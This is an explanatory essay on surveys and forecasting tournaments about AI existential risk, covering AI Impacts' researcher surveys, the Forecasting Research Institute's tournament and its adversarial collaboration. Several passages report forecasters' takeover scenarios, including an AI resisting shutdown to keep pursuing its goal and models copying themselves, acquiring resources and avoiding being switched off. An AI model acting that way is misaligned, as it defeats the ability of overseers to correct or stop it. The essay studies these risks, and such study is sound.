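Risk estimates also did not rise when timelines shortened. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the median risk stayed the same on every question that appeared in both. On the "extremely bad" question, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If researchers thought earlier arrival was much more dangerous, their risk estimates should have risen. This is weak evidence, however, because public discussion of AI safety and regulation also changed a lot that year and could have affected their answers.

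### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Since 85% of the researchers didn't take part, the results could suffer from non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others. The survey found that about 40% gave extinction-level outcomes a chance of at least 10%, but the true share would then be only about 20%. At the overall response rate of 15%, this would mean that roughly a third of the worried researchers answered, compared with about one in nine of the rest.

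A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. An ordinary rate doesn't rule out bias, however, and in arguing against bias AI Impacts relies more on how little people knew about the survey when they decided whether to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Some people may have recognised Grace's name or the organisation's. When Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022, they made no systematic difference to the response rate, though this wasn't a careful experiment.

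AI Impacts found that women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Since women made up only about a tenth of the researchers, this can't have changed the results much. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were also less likely to respond. They expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did, and their median risk estimates were higher, so their lower response rate made the results look slightly less alarming.

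The most useful check compares respondents by how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% said they had thought about them "a great deal". Among those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The 5% median therefore can't be due to people with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

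The other 85% may still think differently, because a researcher who found the whole subject silly might have thought about it very little and also ignored the invitation. The finding also makes the 5% less convincing as expert judgement. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this", so an estimate from someone who chose that option is probably closer to a first reaction than to a considered view. But people who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so there is no sign that more thought would have lowered the estimates.

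Even if everyone surveyed had answered, AI researchers might be an unrepresentative group to ask about timelines, because people who expect rapid progress in AI have more reason to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

### Funding, affiliation and the word "extinction"

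Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey. Grace replied that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money also went on paying respondents, to reduce bias.

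This answers the charge that the team shaped its results for money, but not the subtler worry that people who already take extinction seriously will write questions that make extinction seem a natural prediction. Surveys with different wording are a better test of that worry.

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, less than half of AI Impacts' 5%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues had changed many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. The different wording may account for part of the gap. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 computational linguists, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.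 Surveys other than AI Impacts' have therefore also found serious concern among a large minority of researchers, but the exact figure of 5% depends on who asks and how.

Scientific American also objected that the question groups extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts accepts much of this objection. It chose the broader wording to include any outcome that would effectively destroy humanity's future, even if some people survived. Literal extinction may well account for only a small share of a respondent's 5%, since some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their written comments. News reports that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstate the survey's finding.

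Respondents may also have meant a much lower probability than they wrote. Members of the public gave far lower estimates when the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament asked for odds of "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains the survey's results. A person who thinks the chance is one in a million, but feels they must enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why they would write 5%, and even harder to see why so many would write 10% or more.

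### Why an open question gave a different picture

In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London surveyed an even larger group, 4,260 AI researchers, according to Tech Brew (2025). They worked in more than 90 countries. The team asked, "What worries you most about AI?" rather than asking for the probability of a given disaster, and sorted the thousands of written answers by hand. Few people mentioned existential risk. The team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

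In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) present the full results and criticise AI Impacts for asking about risk in terms of probabilities. Grace considers their methods weaker than those of AI Impacts. Their response rate was 4%, they appear to have excluded a fifth of the completed surveys, and she found no report of any attempt to measure non-response bias. These are real weaknesses, though Grace is not a neutral judge. But the two surveys can differ this much even if both are accurate.

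A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and also see AI-generated misinformation spreading every day. This researcher would answer 5% when AI Impacts asked for a probability, and so count among the worried half of its sample. But if the London team asked for their greatest worry, they would write "misinformation", and the team would record no concern about extinction.

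AI Impacts' respondents answered similarly when they rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when AI Impacts ranked the scenarios by the share of people who chose "extreme". In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found such ratings hard to reconcile with the probabilities, since anyone who believed in a 10% chance of extinction ought to be extremely concerned about it. Some respondents may have expected the catastrophe to come after the thirty years, and others may not have connected the percentage they gave with how worried they felt.

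Their views on alignment were similarly mixed. The survey described the problem that advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Just over half of respondents called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. Respondents also estimated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median estimate was below 50% only for taking actions to gain power, the behaviour that Carlsmith's argument depends on.

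Each kind of question has its own bias. Mentioning extinction prompts people to consider something they might never have raised, and asking for one main worry leaves out their others. The London survey is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it can't show that they consider it impossible, or even that they would put its probability below 5%.

In both surveys, optimists about AI's overall effect outnumbered pessimists. In London's sample, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 sample, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

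## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 participants. FRI wanted people to spend much longer on questions like those in AI Impacts' survey, which takes about 15 minutes to fill in, and to argue about them and explain their answers. Of the participants, 89 were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general, including about 30 AI specialists.

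According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, participants refined their forecasts and written reasons with the help of teammates over the tournament's four stages. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen people, most known only by anonymous usernames, who argued in comment threads. The organisers assigned everyone at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

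### How to reward a forecast about 2100

Tournaments usually wait for the outcome and then score the forecast. A common rule is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

$$(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and honesty pays. Someone who really thinks an event is 20% likely can expect a score of 0.16 if they say 20%, but 0.17 if they say 10% or 30%.

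Paying forecasters for accuracy can't work for extinction by 2100. Participants would have to wait 78 years for their money, and nobody would be left to collect it if extinction happened, so anyone who cared only about the money should answer 0%. Survival would also be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Extinction forecasts of 0.38% and 3% imply survival probabilities of 99.62% and 97%, so seeing humanity survive would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

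For forecasts about years after 2030, FRI instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest scored higher, and the organisers could calculate the scores as soon as everyone had answered.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, use a simple example to explain the idea of rewarding people for predicting others' opinions. Organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If you expect the other team to study the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. The organisers have to rule out easier strategies, such as agreeing on a number in advance or making a lazy guess and expecting everyone else to do so too.

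Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters scored only on predicting other people's forecasts were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. This is encouraging for short-range questions, but the method can't detect an error that everyone shares. If all the forecasters underestimate AI, someone who correctly predicts their underestimate gets an excellent score.

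FRI also gave prizes for good written explanations, because it wanted arguments that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. A recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change people's views in the right direction.

### What the two groups predicted

These questions covered only catastrophes and extinction caused by AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

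| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2100 was only 8 times as high. The experts' 3% for 2100 is close to the 5% that published AI researchers gave in the 2022 survey, although the survey question also counted permanent disempowerment and had no deadline.

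The two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. The experts' median probability of one by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely it thought an AI catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. The groups more or less agreed on this, at 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

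The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, about twice AI's, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a fifth of AI's. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because AI might deliberately hunt down survivors. FRI also asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Both gave AI the largest share, despite the superforecasters' low estimates of its risk.

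Individual forecasts varied far more than the groups' medians. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, analysed 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, including those of experts in other fields. Grilo reports annual risks. Over the whole period, they amount to about 0.0001% (one in a million) at the 5th percentile, 1% at the median and 37% at the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile is therefore nearly 400,000 times the 5th, whereas the groups' medians differ 8-fold. This range excludes seven people, six of them superforecasters, who answered exactly zero. Grilo supposes that they meant an extremely low probability, since nobody can be infinitely confident that AI won't cause extinction.

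### The arguments they gave

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. People with low estimates doubted that making existing kinds of model bigger would ever produce AGI, and noted that earlier predictions of AGI had failed. Others answered that AI was already progressing faster than experts had predicted. One forecaster listed four AI systems that looked extremely impressive and guessed that most researchers ten years earlier would have thought such abilities very unlikely by 2022.

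One team wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. About two million people live in the Sahara, and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes that don't need the rest of civilisation. An AI system would gain little by searching every island and jungle village for survivors. Another team compared people in such remote places to raccoons, which humans have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat. Several teams also expected people to fight back. An AI system trying to kill everyone would first need chips, mines and robots, and the world's armed forces could attack before it got them.

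The worried forecasters replied that AI wouldn't need to hunt people down. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, and either change would affect even the remotest tribe. This answers the point about isolated people only if AI is powerful enough to alter the whole planet, and many of the sceptics doubted that such AI would exist this century. Worried teams also mentioned engineered pathogens, nuclear war, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has thought of yet.

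Sceptics also saw no reason for AI systems to wish humans harm, and one team asked why AI would compete for resources on Earth when there is so much more in space. The usual reply was that even without ill will, an AI system might try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. Sceptics expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because of the obvious danger, while the worried side expected people to hand over control because AI would do the job much more efficiently. One team added that it would take only one careless developer to do this.

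The argument about remote survivors can't explain most of the gap between the groups, because it applies only to extinction. The groups were nearly as far apart on the risk of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

Different timelines don't explain most of the disagreement either. After the tournament, FRI asked participants for the chance of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world just as profoundly. The first row below gives the earlier forecasts of only the people who answered this question, so it differs slightly from the medians for all participants above.

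| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 is about 9 times the superforecasters' with no condition, and 6 times when both groups assume AGI by 2070. The ratio fell to 3 when FRI asked them to assume that world output grows by more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters still said 1%, but the experts said 3%. So few experts answered that the difference between their 3% here and their 6% under the AGI assumption may not mean much.

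The conditional figures may also include extinction from causes other than AI. The question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "human extinction" and didn't say that AI had to be the cause. The medians of 1% and 6% by 2100 are the same as the figures the superforecasters and the full group of experts had given in the tournament for extinction from all causes. If some people answered this broader question, the assumption of AGI raised their estimates of AI risk by less than the table suggests.

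### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) hoped that months of discussion would bring the two groups closer. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants and even though participants were offered money for persuading others. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI went back to a few of the forecasters, and most still didn't want to change their answers.

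Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence properly. A well-informed person's disagreement is some evidence that you are wrong, so each side should have moved at least part of the way toward the other. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on long-run questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This is weak evidence of bias, because the same pattern would appear if those participants believed that AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable.

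Some participants pointed to practical problems with the discussion. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten most of the details. Another thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject and wanted to set up calls. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. He would have concentrated on a few central points of disagreement, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute later tried a more focused approach in an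 experiment with 22 participants.

The experts may also have been unusual. About 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9%. One commenter suggested that entering a long forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for an expert, so the experts who stayed were probably more open than their colleagues to unconventional ideas, including that AI might kill everyone. McCluskey, who met only some of the participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The 3% median is therefore poor evidence of what AI experts in general believed, though AI Impacts' much larger survey suggests that it wasn't far off.

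### Percentages and odds

FRI also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates who weren't in the tournament. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI, similar to the experts' answers.

In a follow-up survey of the same group, FRI changed the question format. It first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median was 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI. The median for all causes was 750,000 times lower than before, although the event and the deadline were the same.

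This is a far larger framing effect than any in the surveys of AI researchers. One commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that people mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where they range from about 5% to 95%, so a low percentage seems to mean "very unlikely". People see odds in settings such as lotteries, where "very unlikely" means one in millions. But the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. Another commenter proposed separating the two by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds.

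The lower answers may not be more accurate. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million is about 650 times lower, even though it should also cover nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The examples about lightning deaths and future presidents may have pulled people's answers down as arbitrarily as answering in percentages had pushed them up.

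The experiment didn't include superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If changing the format lowered the experts' answers by even a factor of a thousand, their 3% would become 0.003%.

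Katja Grace addresses the same worry about her own survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%. If 5% stood for something tiny, 10% and 50% presumably would too, and she thinks it would be strange for so many researchers to make the same mistake across the scale. She knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, and says that even if others replicate it, nobody has shown that answers in odds are more reliable. If the effect were real, she would also expect people to lower their estimates as they thought more about the subject and came across other rare events, but the researchers who had thought about it most did not give lower figures.

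Her point about rounding is less convincing than it looks, because the college graduates did what she finds hard to imagine. Their median was 5%, not 0% or 1%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million, which rounding can't explain. The comparison with researchers who had thought more is better evidence, since it concerns the people whose answers are in question. But it isn't conclusive, because those who think most about AI risk may do so because they were already worried. Giving the odds version to a random half of the next survey's respondents would be a much more direct test.

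### Which forecasters were more accurate

The reciprocal scores offer one way to decide which forecasters to trust without waiting until 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. If forecasters who are better at predicting other people's forecasts are also better at predicting events, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

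There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew from years of forecasting together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. People also tend to assume that others agree with them, and the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone with an unusually high estimate would therefore score poorly whether or not the estimate was right.

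The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

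Both groups underestimated AI's progress in their answers to four questions. Three were about AI's scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
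|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, though it surprised them too. The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

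Both groups easily beat the educated members of the public on accuracy, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

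The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to distrust their timelines. It is a weaker reason to distrust their P(doom), because they gave a median probability of only 1% to extinction by 2100 even when they assumed AGI by 2070. To reach the experts' 6%, they would have to change their minds about what happens after AGI arrives, and none of the 38 questions covered that.

The people who forecast the near future best also disagreed about the long-run danger. FRI compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

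## The experiment that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together

The 2022 tournament couldn't show whether worried and sceptical forecasters would have moved closer with more time and fewer subjects to cover. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025.

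The organisers picked 22 people for their opposing views on AI risk. The eleven sceptics had all taken part in the tournament, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%, but three put it at 10% or lower.

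The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them joined three question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers might change their estimates. The rest of the discussion took place on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

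### How far the two groups moved

Every forecaster estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year (about 1% of its size in 2022) or the population below one million. A takeover that left billions of people alive would not necessarily count, so the estimates aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

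| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. Six members of that group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said. Another went from 65% to 55%, partly because they now thought AI was more likely to take over without killing everyone, at least at first. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

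The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap. The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the worried group's was 32%. The ratio between the medians is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but they still differ by 31 percentage points.

### Whether they understood each other

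After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not fully understood the case for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. The worried participants knew that sceptics wanted real-life evidence and thought killing everyone would be hard, while the sceptics knew that the other side saw alignment as an unsolved problem and expected competition to make companies careless.

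A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an exception. The sceptics' version of the worried case left out the first argument on the worried group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares had made the same argument against Carlsmith. The omission matters because one of the sceptics' own main arguments was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Three of the eleven worried participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some participants said the other group had misunderstood them.

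A related explanation is that sceptics know less about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may persuade people who read them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. In the experiment, the sceptics read the arguments, questioned experts and still ended with a median forecast of 0.12%, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain much of their scepticism. But they had firm views, and the organisers had picked them partly for their low forecasts, so their reaction is weak evidence of how someone with an open mind would respond.

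It is not unusual for adversarial collaborations to leave people unconvinced. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among surveyed scholars who had taken part in one, about 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the forecasters mostly had only each other's arguments, which may be a weak reason to change a considered view.

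### Powerful AI this century, but human control for longer

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. AI counted as powerful if a panel of economists judged it better than humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. This is close to many definitions of AGI, so the gap between the groups' risk estimates can't come from disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century. If catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI arriving gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group, which are about as far apart as the unconditional estimates.

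The organisers asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

In follow-up calls and written comments, the sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Even if AI could do 95% of cognitive work, the remaining tasks might be important and hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. AI would also need physical abilities to gain control of resources, and robots might take much longer to develop than software. People might also decide not to use AI. The sceptics' median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed was 20%, compared with 4% for the worried group.

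The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The worried participants gave a median chance of 43% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before the end of 2070, while the sceptics gave a median of 2%. The highest estimate among the sceptics, 11%, was below the lowest among the worried participants, 15%.

Timelines therefore do matter to the disagreement, but the important one is for AI that can overpower humanity, which is much closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Someone who doesn't expect such AI until 2450 will give a low risk for 2100, whatever they think would happen afterwards. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. However, the organisers didn't ask the sceptics to suppose that AI would displace humans by 2045, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain if the two groups agreed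 on that date.

A survey about the next thousand years covered a broad set of bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in the median country's well-being score to below 4 out of 10, from 5.7 in 2020–2022.

| Median chance of a bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
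| None in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% shows that the sceptics forecast a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the worried group 40%. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within a thousand years. For the period after 2100, the sceptics forecast more risk than the worried group, which seems to have expected the outcome, good or bad, to be decided this century.

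But the two groups may have had very different disasters in mind. When they estimated each outcome separately for the period before 2100, the worried group gave the highest probability, 12%, to AI deliberately causing extinction. The sceptics gave that 0.02%. Their highest figure was 4%, for humans using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. For later centuries, both groups estimated only the whole set of outcomes together. The 30% and 40% are therefore good evidence that both groups expected AI to be dangerous in the long run, but not that they agreed about the risk of extinction.

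Besides timing, the two groups disagreed about what goals AI systems would have. A sceptic with the alias Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some of the other sceptics would consider this high. Many of the worried participants expected AI systems with almost any ambitious goal to treat humans as a threat or use up resources that people need. One of them, Stella, argued that somebody would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that systems made safe by limiting what they could do could not stop it.

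### How to score a crux

The organisers also tested whether the disagreement came from different expectations about the next few years. They and the participants developed about 250 ideas into a list of possible cruxes, which were yes-or-no questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants estimated the chance that each answer would be "yes", and the existential risk if it was. The organisers could then calculate each person's estimate of the risk if the answer was "no".

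A good crux brings two people's estimates closer together on average once the answer is known. If $q$ is the chance of a "yes", the gap they should expect afterwards is

$$q\times(\text{gap if yes})+(1-q)\times(\text{gap if no})$$

The best-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, the one with the median score was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the worried group (both aliases).

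| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael disagree about the chance of a "yes", so the method uses the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of about 22%. The expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues' published score uses a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities. On that scale, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

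A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They converge on average only because a "no" is more likely and would reassure Yael, and only if the average uses Blake's lower probability of a "yes". With Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster's estimates for "yes" and "no" must average out to their current estimate. Someone who expects to be less worried in 2030 should be less worried now. This makes it hard for any single question to score well, especially with sceptics. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%.

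### The cruxes they found

The METR question was the best one for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting two slightly different versions together. No other question was best for more than seven pairs. The table gives each group's median answers to the METR question and some of the others. For comparison, the sceptical group initially put existential risk at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%.

| By 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: worried | Risk if "yes": sceptics | Risk if "yes": worried |
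|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Computing needed for a top result in a major field of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 15% | 0.3% | 32% |
| Superforecasters' median AI risk reaches 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their P(doom) | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
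| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |

A "yes" to the METR question would have left the worried group's median no higher than its original 25%, because its members disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Five would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. But one, Ume, would have gone from 60% to 3%, because a system willing to show people such abilities would probably be aligned. Among the sceptics, Kim would have gone from 0.02% to 5%, because a self-copying AI that nobody could find would be "an incredibly scary thing".

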